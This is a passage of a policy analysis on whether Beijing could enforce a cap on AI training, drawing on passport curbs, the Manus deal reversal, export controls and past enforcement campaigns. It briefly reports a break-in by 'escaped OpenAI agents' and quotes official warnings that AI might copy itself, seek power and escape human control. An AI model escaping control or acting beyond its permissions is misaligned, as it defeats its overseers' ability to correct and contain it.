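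His proposal would catch a dangerous model before its public release but would miss one used only inside the company. To enforce a training cap, Beijing would have to make companies register large training runs in advance, stating how many chips and operations each run would use. Data centres could then refuse any large job that had no registration number.

Companies would probably resist. In 2023 the regulator proposed that all training data comply with the government's information controls and be true and accurate. Scholars objected publicly, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final rules were much softer. In December 2025 regulators tried again with draft rules for companion chatbots. According to the New York Times, the draft would have allowed training only on government-approved information. The Carnegie Endowment considered this training-data requirement the draft's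 most burdensome demand on companies' operations. The final version, in force since July 2026, was softer overall.

These disputes were about training data, so they are an imperfect guide to a cap on computation. But they show that companies can weaken rules on training before the rules take effect. Companies would have less room to lobby if Xi had already agreed to a specific cap with Washington.

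### Passports

DeepSeek employees who worked on its models had to hand in their passports in 2025, according to insiders cited in The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. It was unclear whether the company or the authorities ordered this, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, also reportedly told headhunters to stop trying to recruit its staff.

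In March that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid unnecessary trips to the United States, without formally banning them. The officials worried that researchers would leak secrets, that American companies would buy valuable technology, or that American authorities would detain executives as bargaining chips.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the practice had spread to senior researchers at other private AI companies, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Employers asked for the researchers' passports because their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. Some described the request as company policy and others as government guidance.

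No public rule sets out these restrictions. The reports of confiscated passports are based on unnamed sources, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented when The Next Web published its account. Similar reports appeared a year apart, so some researchers probably did give up their passports, but outsiders don't know how many, at which companies or on whose orders. The travel rule in the state secrets law does not obviously cover a researcher who knows only commercial secrets.

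Travel approval would help enforce a limit by keeping people and their know-how within the state's reach. A team that wanted to escape a training cap by moving to Singapore couldn't easily leave, and officials could question its members. But travel approval wouldn't stop the team from doing a forbidden training run in Hangzhou.

Travel approval would be more useful for hiding a breach. Vladimir Pasechnik, who exposed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected during a trip to Paris. A Chinese researcher without a passport could not defect that way, or let something slip to a foreign colleague at a conference abroad. The restrictions reportedly cover people working on ordinary commercial models, so a travel ban for a secret team wouldn't stand out. The Next Web doubts that China could enforce them consistently for several thousand researchers, but a covert project might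 need to control only a few dozen.

Officials have also discussed treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*, which cites Reuters. Under such a rule, an engineer could face a national security charge for revealing a company's secrets even if the state had never classified them.

An agreement could give inspectors the right to interview researchers abroad. The UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors this right in Iraq in 2002 and let them take interviewees' families out of the country. The inspectors left four months later without using it. For such interviews to work, China would have to let its researchers travel, and the researchers would have to believe they could speak safely.

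### Foreign money

According to *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026), China's state planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun (another model developer) and ByteDance in late April 2026 not to accept American investment without government clearance. The agency issued the instruction privately, so its exact terms are unknown. Moonshot was trying to raise $1 billion at the time. The United States had already restricted its own investors from backing Chinese AI companies.

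The instruction would help enforcement a little, because it leaves young companies more dependent on Chinese investors, and officials could refuse clearance to companies that don't comply with a cap.

Keeping American investors out would also remove some people who might notice a breach, because an investor with a board seat may see budgets, contracts and research plans. But investors often see much less, as DeepSeek's backers found, so this instruction would do less to hide a project than the travel restrictions would.

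### How Beijing undid the Manus sale

The best evidence that Beijing can make an AI company obey a costly order comes from Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports on its own. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), in 2025 the company raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated in Singapore. Moving to Singapore helped it avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies.

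Meta bought the business on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating almost immediately. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds.

By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again. It gave affected users until 23 August to back up their data before it deleted what they had created since the sale (ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)).

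Manus's founders were back in charge by September. The company's future ownership was still unsettled, and there was talk of Tencent becoming its largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

Beijing therefore reversed a finished sale between a company registered in Singapore and one in California. It had some leverage over both, since the Singapore company's founders are Chinese and Meta sells a lot of advertising to Chinese exporters. The reversal is much stronger evidence of Beijing's power than the reports about passports, because the order is public, both companies acted on it and the result is visible.

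Beijing might not be able to enforce a training cap as effectively. Meta's ownership of Manus was public, so officials didn't have to discover the deal or take the companies' word that it was over. A secret training run would be much harder to find. The reversal also took more than seven months from the sale, while the training run in the example would take 100 days. Beijing could order the company to delete the finished model, but its engineers would still know how they had made it, just as Meta may have kept whatever it learned from Manus.

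The power to block sales could also help the state hide its own breach. A foreign buyer examines a company's technology, contracts and staff before it pays, and sees more once it owns the company. By blocking the sale, Beijing could keep the buyer from finding a secret project, and could cite the Manus case to claim that it was following its usual policy.

### Controls on technology leaving China

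On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest are in solar power and biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The government would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26, which companies could still export if they complied with the rules.

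The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. They would also cover some designs for advanced AI chips.

A company would need to check the rules before installing a model with restricted technology on a customer's overseas servers. It could still let foreigners use the same model online, because the draft excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already published in papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

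China's proposed export controls on AI technologies were still a draft in late October, but companies already had to register some transfers in advance under a separate rule that took effect on 16 October, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) reports. Registration gives the government notice of a transfer, whereas a licence requirement would let the government refuse it.

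The proposal followed months of private talks between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Yet the heads of Chinese labs said in July that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). The published draft is milder than the toughest option and would let companies keep releasing many models openly.

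Export controls could help Beijing enforce limits on training abroad, but they wouldn't stop a company from training a forbidden model at home. Training abroad matters because, according to Asia Society, leading Chinese developers still rely largely on foreign chips, which they reach through overseas partners. If sending code or an unfinished model to a foreign data centre counted as an export, registration would give Beijing a record of the project before it started. But a Chinese company training its own model on rented foreign machines might escape the rules if they covered only transfers to foreign customers.

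The same controls could make a breach by the state harder to detect. If Beijing kept the best models in China, foreign researchers could no longer download and examine them, though they might still be able to send them prompts over the internet.

Officials could also argue that showing a model's code to foreign inspectors is an export, so an agreement would need to exempt inspections. Beijing could grant an exemption for commercial models fairly easily, but would be most reluctant to grant one for models trained on sensitive state data or agents built for the armed forces.

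## Whether central orders are carried out

All these powers depend on the officials who use them. The Manus reversal shows that Beijing can enforce a single order against one company over a public deal. A cap on training would have to hold for years, in every city with a large data centre, against companies and officials who would gain from breaking it. China's record with other costly orders gives some idea of how well a cap would be enforced.

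### Why orders lose force on the way down

Several parts of the government share responsibility for AI. The internet regulator registers chatbots, the industry ministry promotes Chinese chips and software, the science ministry supports research, and the state planning agency steers the building of data centres. Ministries of equal rank can't give each other orders, and a province ranks as high as a ministry. A company refused by one of these bodies can therefore seek support from another. Political scientists call this arrangement fragmented authoritarianism. The top leadership can settle any dispute that it hears about and has time to address.

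Local governments have their own reasons to protect companies. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes provinces and cities competing to attract talent and invest in AI and other favoured industries. A successful lab pays taxes, employs local people and helps the careers of the officials who backed it, and those same officials may then have to help inspect it.

When central orders aren't carried out, Beijing usually responds with a campaign. The leadership picks a problem, officials learn that their careers depend on solving it, and results often come quickly. When the leadership turns to something else, officials do too, and the problem can return.

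A Narrow Path, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a treaty that would ban the most powerful AI models for 20 years. Each country would set up a regulator, independent of its politicians, with the power to shut down training runs, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. A critique of the proposal warns that developers and local officials might nudge regulators into sidestepping the treaty, and gives several examples of how Chinese officials and companies might gradually weaken such a regulator.

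The best example is the national clean-air plan of 2013 to 2017. Local governments in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors, who bypassed the local authorities. Something similar could happen with an AI lab that a province has adopted as its champion, as Anhui has done with iFlytek. Local officials might influence the lab's safety assessments, filter what the national regulator hears and put off inspections.

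Another example, the payments company Ant Group, founded by Jack Ma, is less convincing. The securities regulator had approved Ant's share sale in 2020 before the leadership stopped it, which shows how little independence Chinese regulators have. But the leadership can also use that power to overrule a regulator that is too lenient about a training run.

Companies might also exploit gaps in the rules. In the critique's example, a lab trains several models, each below the cap, passes an audit and then merges them into a more capable model. It is unclear how closely merged models could match a single large one, but a well-written cap would count them as one project.

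The proposed remedies begin with the example of China's civil nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections alongside Chinese agencies that answer to Party-led ministries. An AI treaty could also send equipment and trainers to local officials, which would be a tactful way to monitor them. Party committees inside the labs could help too. Most of these measures would strengthen Beijing's control over its own provinces and companies, but only the foreign involvement would help against a breach that Beijing itself had ordered.

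### The campaign against technology companies

Between late 2020 and 2022, Beijing acted against some of the country's richest companies. On 3 November 2020, ten days after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators, it stopped Ant's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised about $34 billion. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its dominance in e-commerce. That July the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's ride-hailing app, two days after it began investigating the company. A year later Didi had left the New York stock exchange and been fined about 8 billion yuan.

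The campaign also reached private tutoring, an industry with far more companies. Rules published on 24 July 2021 barred companies from making a profit by teaching school subjects to children of compulsory school age. New Oriental, one of the largest, laid off 60,000 people. By early 2022 the education ministry counted fewer than 10,000 tutoring centres, down from about 124,000. But many tutors kept teaching in flats and cafés, or posed as domestic helpers, and often charged more than before.

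None of the big companies openly resisted, even though the campaign helped reduce the value of Chinese technology shares by more than $1 trillion. Beijing could also see at once whether they had obeyed, because nobody can list a company or run a national ride-hailing service in secret. Private lessons, however, were easy to hide, and parents and tutors had no reason to report each other.

Beijing eased the pressure when the economy weakened. In April 2022 the Politburo, the Party's second-highest decision-making body, promised to support internet companies. Didi's app returned in January 2023. That July, regulators fined Ant about 7 billion yuan and said most of the problems in big internet companies' financial businesses had gone. In February 2025, Xi hosted Ma, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and other founders at a meeting to encourage private business. Beijing kept the tutoring rules, but by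 2024 it was enforcing them less strictly. The campaign hit its main targets within days but stayed at full strength for less than two years. A cap on AI might have to survive several economic slowdowns.

### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency mining is a closer match for hidden AI development because miners fill warehouses with specialised chips, use a lot of electricity and can make large profits by ignoring a ban. Their machines guess at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the winners receive new coins. Analysts measure mining by its hashrate, the number of guesses per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second.

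In May and June 2021 the central government told provinces to shut down the Bitcoin mines. Researchers at the University of Cambridge were already mapping where Bitcoin was mined worldwide. Most miners join pools, which combine their machines and share the winnings. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, three or four pools, covering about a third of the world's mining power (hashrate), gave the researchers country totals based on their members' internet addresses. The first two figures below come from Rauchs (2021), *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, and the rest from Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

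| Month | China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.29% |
| January 2022 | 21.11% |

China's share was falling well before the ban, so the ban explains only part of the decline. The researchers also doubt that the share really fell to zero. Miners could hardly have found or built secret sites for 30 EH/s of machines within a month, so many had probably kept running and hidden their location by routing their connections through other countries. The same data regularly show substantial mining in Germany and Ireland, where the researchers know of no meaningful activity. Distant connections cost miners some income because their results arrive later, so once the first shock had passed, many seem to have gone back to Chinese connections and reappeared in the figures. If every machine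 counted in September had also been running in August, China's true share in August would have been about a quarter.

The ban still had a large effect. Analysts can estimate the network's total hashrate from how fast it adds new transactions, wherever the machines are. That total fell from an average of roughly 150 EH/s in January 2021 to 57 EH/s on 27 June, so a great many machines did stop. By January 2022 China had recovered to about 40 EH/s. That was somewhat more than half of its April 2021 level, if the network was about as big that April as in January.

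Some of the remaining miners were using the state's electricity. Investigators in Jiangsu province found about 4,500 internet addresses linked to mining, roughly a fifth of which belonged to public bodies, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021). Many of these miners may have been employees taking free power rather than agencies that had decided to mine. But Fortune (2021) also reported that in November the government said it would step up its search for state-owned companies still supporting miners.

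Officials looked for hidden crypto mines by checking for unusual electricity use and tracing internet addresses. Small miners could still escape detection by making deals with factories, whose normal electricity use would help disguise theirs, according to The Block's *China's escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021).

Local protection could hide much larger operations. Shen reported in the South China Morning Post that Xiao Yi, the Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, gave miners money and electricity subsidies between 2017 and 2021. According to The Block (2021), Xiao and a local businessman signed a deal with the mining company Genesis for "supercomputing" data centres worth more than $1.6 billion, for which the city would supply land and political support. One company in Fuzhou ran more than 160,000 machines at its peak. Prosecutors said Xiao covered up the mining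 by having officials fake statistics and reclassify the electricity, according to VOI's *Chinese Government Official Sentenced To Life In Prison For Illegal Operations*.

Most of this happened before Beijing banned mining in 2021; until then it had only discouraged it. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. The sentence may frighten other local leaders, but the mine had already operated for about four years.

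Mining has survived in China ever since. The Cambridge map stops in January 2022, but Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor, makes separate estimates from pool data, machine sales and the software that miners install (method in *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). It ranked China third in the world in late 2025, with 14.1% of all mining, or about 145 EH/s. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that this had fallen to 12.2%, or 115 EH/s, by mid-2026, and partly credits enforcement in Xinjiang. Bitcoin's price had also halved since October 2025, so some miners would have quit anyway.

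A crackdown in Xinjiang in December 2025 suggests how Bitcoin mining survives in China. Jack Jianping Kong, who runs the chipmaker Nano Labs, estimated that the crackdown shut down at least 400,000 machines and cut the world's hashrate by about 100 EH/s. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) put the lasting loss closer to 20 EH/s, because much of the drop came from American miners who had switched off during a cold snap. It also suggested that officials had tolerated mines in remote parts of Xinjiang until people bragged about them on social media.

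### A banned gas that foreigners found

Foreign scientists helped to end another illegal business, the production of CFC-11. This gas, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. Countries agreed in a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to stop producing it by 2010.

The amount of CFC-11 in the air should then have fallen faster, but from 2013 it fell more slowly. Monitoring stations on Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded growing spikes in CFC-11 when the wind blew from nearby industrial areas. Scientists used weather data to trace the polluted air mainly to Shandong and Hebei, as some of them recount in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China*. The scientists think some foam makers may have gone back to CFC-11 because a legal substitute was becoming scarce.

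Emissions from eastern China rose from about 7,200 tonnes a year in 2008–12 to 15,000 in 2014–17, then fell to about 5,000 in 2019. These figures come from *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), a summary by NOAA, the American government's atmospheric research agency. The decline in eastern China probably accounts for more than half of the worldwide decrease, though the uncertainty is large.

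Foreign studies and investigations led the Chinese government to crack down, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*, but they may not have been the only reason production fell. Emissions of two related gases, an ingredient of CFC-11 and a by-product, fell earlier, which implies that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. The first foreign study did not come out until May 2018. By then, Beijing's own environmental inspectors had visited both Hebei and Shandong, and may have frightened some producers.

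The scientists were also lucky with geography. They say the puzzle would have remained unsolved if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south. Beijing also gained very little from illegal foam, so it had good reason to stop the problem once foreigners had exposed it. If foreigners exposed a training run that Beijing had ordered, they would need a way to put pressure on Beijing itself.

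### Orders to stop buying Nvidia chips

Beijing has also told AI developers to give up some of their computing power, although its aim was to help Chinese chipmakers, not to slow AI down. It rarely publishes these instructions, so most of what is known comes from unnamed people quoted in the press.

In August 2025, officials from the industry ministry and other regulators asked Alibaba, ByteDance and others to justify their orders for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules (Wu and Olcott, *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips*, 2025). In September the internet regulator told companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of them, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses*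 (2025). The Financial Times first reported that the order covered all of Nvidia's AI chips but soon dropped the word "all", according to a correction to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

Some companies lost little by obeying. Lamba's *TikTok Barred from Nvidia Chips by Chinese Regulators* reports that demand for the chip was weak and that several big companies had already decided against it. ByteDance had more to lose, since it bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company. In November regulators reportedly barred it from using them in new data centres. Al Jazeera's *China blocks ByteDance from Nvidia chip use* (2025) adds that regulators had already asked companies in August to stop ordering Nvidia's AI chips. The further order for ByteDance suggests that the August request was not enough.

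The next dispute was over the H200, a much more powerful chip that Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell. In early January 2026 Chinese officials reportedly asked some companies to halt their orders (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*). Within days there were reports that Beijing would soon allow purchases for commercial use, but not for the armed forces, government agencies, critical infrastructure or state-owned companies. Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000 once they had permission, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip import* (2026). An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so either order alone could have reached the invented cap of 10²⁷ operations in about 145 days.

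The best evidence of obedience here is that both companies waited for permission. They plainly wanted the chips, and no public reports show either openly defying an order. By mid-2026 Alvin Wang Graylin was saying that Beijing had turned down the H200, so the companies may never have received most of what they wanted. But Beijing did not have to rely on them to obey, because legal Nvidia chips come from a single designer and arrive in large shipments that customs officers can stop.

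Companies could still rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. Yu wrote in September 2026 that imported chips still dominated the most advanced part of China's AI hardware. Beijing seems to have had a good deal of control over what China's biggest companies bought openly, but much less over the foreign chips they used.

### What a forbidden training run would resemble

Beijing got its way most reliably when it had a few well-known targets whose behaviour it could easily see.

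| Order | Targets | How officials could spot disobedience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant and Didi, 2020–22 | Two famous companies | Their business was public | Obeyed within days |
| Tutoring, 2021 | About 124,000 centres | Classrooms were visible, private lessons were not | Most centres closed, private lessons continued |
| Mining, 2021 | Large mines and many small ones | Electricity use and internet addresses | Many machines stopped, but at least a fifth of the world's mining was in China by September |
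| CFC-11, after 2018 | Scattered producers and foam makers | Air monitoring in South Korea and Japan | Emissions back to their old level by 2019 |
| Nvidia chips, 2025–26 | A handful of big buyers | Large orders passing through customs | No known open defiance, but other sources of chips |

A run on 290,000 chips would mostly resemble the cases with few targets, because only a small number of companies could attempt it. The run would also be harder to scatter than a cryptocurrency mine. Each mining machine makes its guesses alone, so an owner can spread 10,000 of them across a hundred sheds and lose little. The chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, which is much easier when they are in one place. Better methods of training across distant sites would make a run easier to scatter.

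The Fuzhou case is the main reason to doubt that a training run's size alone would lead to its detection. If Fuzhou's 160,000 machines used about 1.3 kilowatts each, which was typical at the time, they drew roughly 210 megawatts, about half as much as the example run. A city leader disguised the operation as a supercomputing project. To prevent a repeat, Beijing could send its own inspectors, as it did for smog, and get electricity records from the national grid companies instead of the city.

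Small experiments have more in common with private tutoring. A campaign would probably drive them out of sight without ending them.

Outsiders would also find it harder to help detect violations than they did with Bitcoin mining or CFC-11. Miners add to the network's total computing power even when they hide their location, and CFC-11 drifts across borders. A training run leaves no such trace abroad, although foreigners might notice the electricity use of a very large site.

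Beijing's motives would also be different. It saw mining as a waste of energy and a financial risk, and none of these orders required it to hold back a technology it badly wants to lead in. Local officials would know this, and some might guess that Beijing would forgive a breach that produced an excellent model.

Beijing would also have much less time to act. The new CFC-11 emissions began about five years before scientists reported them publicly. To stop a 100-day training run, officials would have to notice the company gathering chips and arranging its electricity supply beforehand.

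## Whether the Party's own security gives it reason to limit AI labs

Beijing would have a stronger reason to enforce a cap on training if it feared that advanced AI could bring down the Communist Party. It would then be protecting itself as well as honouring a deal with Washington, so it might keep enforcing the cap through an economic slump or a diplomatic quarrel. The Party does have reasons to fear AI, but most of them call for limits other than a cap on training.

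### What the Party fears, and what it would limit

The oldest of these fears is losing control over what people read. By early 2020, Party officials had begun to worry that apps that choose each user's news by algorithm could push aside the stories the state wanted at the top, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Chatbots are harder to control because they write answers that no censor has seen. Beijing tests what chatbots say, requires labels on AI-generated material, and removed 960,000 items in a three-month campaign, as Woo (2025) reports in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*. None of this requires smaller models, because the censors judge a model by what it says. Even one trained with 10²⁷ operations would satisfy them if it avoided forbidden subjects.

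The Party also dislikes private companies that become powerful enough to challenge it, as its 2020 crackdown on Jack Ma's companies showed. The owner of the best AI might one day know more than the government and have more influence over the public. That gives the Party a reason to control who owns the strongest models, who sits on the boards of the companies that build them, and who may use them. It could also justify a cap on private companies' AI, but not on the state's.

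Job losses from AI could cause unrest. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, before AI could do much office work, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. If AI put many graduates out of work, Beijing could discourage layoffs or slow AI adoption in some industries. A training cap would be a less direct remedy, because companies could keep replacing workers with the models they already had.

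Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This threat is a reason to restrict access to models that are good at hacking, and perhaps to stop labs from releasing them for anyone to download. But Beijing has little reason to cap its own labs alone, since that would leave the American models untouched and could weaken China's defences. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate a July break-in by escaped OpenAI agents because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. Beijing might still accept a cap on Chinese labs in exchange for one on American labs.

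Only the fear of systems that nobody controls is a direct reason to limit training. Such a system could be dangerous inside the lab, before any regulator tests it or any customer uses it. A government that took this danger seriously would want to limit very large training runs, or the use of AI to build better AI, and would have to apply the limit to its own labs too.

Chen seems to rank these fears differently from campaigners for an AI treaty. His essay put threats to social stability first, naming deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" (attempts to manipulate what a population believes). Cyberthreats came second, and he did not mention human extinction, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) reports that he saw an immediate risk to the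 Party's hold on power. Chen's job is to look for spies and subversion, so the leadership may rank the threats differently. But his essay shows that an official can be very worried about AI and the Party's survival without having an obvious reason to cap training.

### What Xi has asked for

Statements by Xi and decisions of the Party's top bodies matter most because ministries have to justify their policies by them. In July 2024 the Central Committee, the Party's leading body of a few hundred senior members, listed AI risks alongside biological hazards and natural disasters and, for the first time, called for monitoring of AI safety. The Economist, quoted in MIRI's collection of Chinese statements, saw this as Xi's clearest signal yet that he took the gravest warnings about AI seriously.

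The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025. At these sessions, members usually hear from an expert and then from Xi, who tells officials what to concentrate on. Xi called the risks of AI "unprecedented" and asked for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". He also called for China to become self-reliant in AI, including in advanced chips and basic software, which would give it more computing power and make it less dependent on America.

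He called for AI to stay under human control in a July 2026 speech to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The speech made four proposals, and safety was the second, after openness and innovation.

Officials could quote all of this to support a cap on training, or just better incident reports. Xi has asked the state to monitor AI, warn of danger and respond when something goes wrong. He has not publicly set a limit on AI capabilities or asked Chinese developers to build more slowly.

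Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closer to criticising the AI race itself. At Davos in January 2025, he warned that "reckless competition among countries" could lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. But he was speaking to foreigners and proposed making rules through the United Nations, and a warning about competition between countries can easily be aimed at Washington.

### AI in the national emergency plan

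In 2025 the government added AI to its National Emergency Response Plan, which sets out how the state handles disasters such as earthquakes and epidemics. This is more practical than a speech because officials who have to plan for an AI emergency need to decide who reports it, who takes charge and which systems they can switch off.

China's Emergency Response Law also covers prevention and early detection, so regulators wouldn't have to wait for a disaster before acting. A 2025 proposal builds on this law, calling on Beijing to require safety policies and tests for dangerous abilities. An AI catastrophe would hurt China's rulers as well as its people, so the Party has reason to want modest precautions against one. Supporters of the proposal add that California, New York and the European Union already have similar requirements, and that Washington would take Chinese calls for cooperation more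 seriously if Beijing did too.

The argument that the Party's own security gives it reason to limit AI labs is a good one because it holds even if the Party doesn't care about foreign opinion. But how much an emergency plan restricts labs depends on which events trigger it. Officials could treat a power cut caused by AI hacking as an emergency and do nothing about a huge training run that had not yet hurt anyone. Safety policies written by the companies would have a similar weakness unless regulators decided which test results should require a company to stop work.

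### Loss of control in the safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework has the most specific official language on AI escaping human control. The internet regulator oversaw its first version, in September 2024. That version says it cannot be ruled out that future AI will obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

The September 2025 version added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it did these things. It also adopted a principle of "preventing loss of control". In an explanation later posted on the regulator's website, an expert said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The third version, released in September 2026, warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

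So the warnings have become stronger with each edition, and they now cover loss of control, the risk that matters most for a limit on AI research. But the framework is still voluntary, and a developer could ignore its advice on this risk without breaking the law.

The regulator and other agencies went a little further in May 2026 with joint guidelines on agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Developers are supposed to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper actions, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. These measures could reduce the damage from an agent that misbehaves, but they wouldn't stop a company from training a more capable one.

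Some scientists who advise the government would like more limits on AI labs. China's AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), was set up in 2025. Its leaders include the policy scholar Xue Lan and the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Zeng signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments. In July 2026 he told a forum in Beijing that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026).

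Their positions show that Beijing is comfortable with people who talk openly about extinction and even lets them represent China abroad. But CnAISDA brings together existing research institutions and has no regulatory power, so it cannot order DeepSeek to stop a training run. MIRI also chose the statements it cites to show that China is interested in an agreement, so they are not a fair sample of what Chinese officials say about AI.

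### The Qiushi essay

Qiushi ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal, published an unusually strong warning about AI on 16 November 2026. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The article also warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that humans did not expect, and could even threaten human survival.

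The Central Committee publishes Qiushi to explain the Party's thinking to its officials, and issues usually open with something by Xi. An ordinary essay in it ranks well below that, and no ministry has to act on it. "Qing Yuan" is probably a pen name, so it's hard to know whose view this is. Still, the editors are very unlikely to print a claim about human survival that they expect the leadership to reject. After an essay like this, a cautious official can raise the subject without seeming to repeat American alarmism.

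*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post warns that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. It adds that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Qing Yuan therefore may not have meant AI that rapidly improves itself, though the sentence about human survival is clear on either reading.

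On 27 November, Qiushi's website republished the whole passage in a separate column, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

The essay's remedies are much milder than its warning and don't include a slowdown. Qing Yuan wants better tools for finding risks, along with laws, monitoring and emergency systems. The essay also calls for governments to draw red lines that nobody may cross, though it doesn't specify where, and to leave industry reasonable room to experiment.

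Qing Yuan also writes that each country should be free to choose its own form of regulation, without having a single model imposed on it. That would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that has one cap and one set of inspectors. Because great powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan proposes that they start by cooperating on less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. In the essay, Qing Yuan blames the distrust largely on "certain countries" that use export controls to divide the AI industry.

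The essay's timing suggests it also had a diplomatic purpose. It came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and the day after the meeting Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. A dramatic warning could help prepare officials for an agreement, or just make China look responsible. The essay is therefore weak evidence that the Party is ready to hold back its own labs, though it is good evidence that the Party now permits talk of human extinction.

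### The promise of faster legislation

The 3 November announcement that China would speed up AI legislation came from an official of the state planning agency, so it carries less political authority than Xi's speeches. But a resulting law could matter more in practice, because companies would have to obey it. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, had told a United Nations meeting in August that China was accelerating its research on broader legislation.

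The state planning agency's main concern is the economy, and it gained influence over AI policy when Beijing was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. It signed the 2023 rules on generative AI after only the internet regulator and ahead of five other bodies, and the order of signatures is one sign of a ministry's influence in China. Given that history, the agency may well support safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as its official promised, but it would probably resist a law that required China's best labs to stop growing.

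### Why the Party also wants powerful AI

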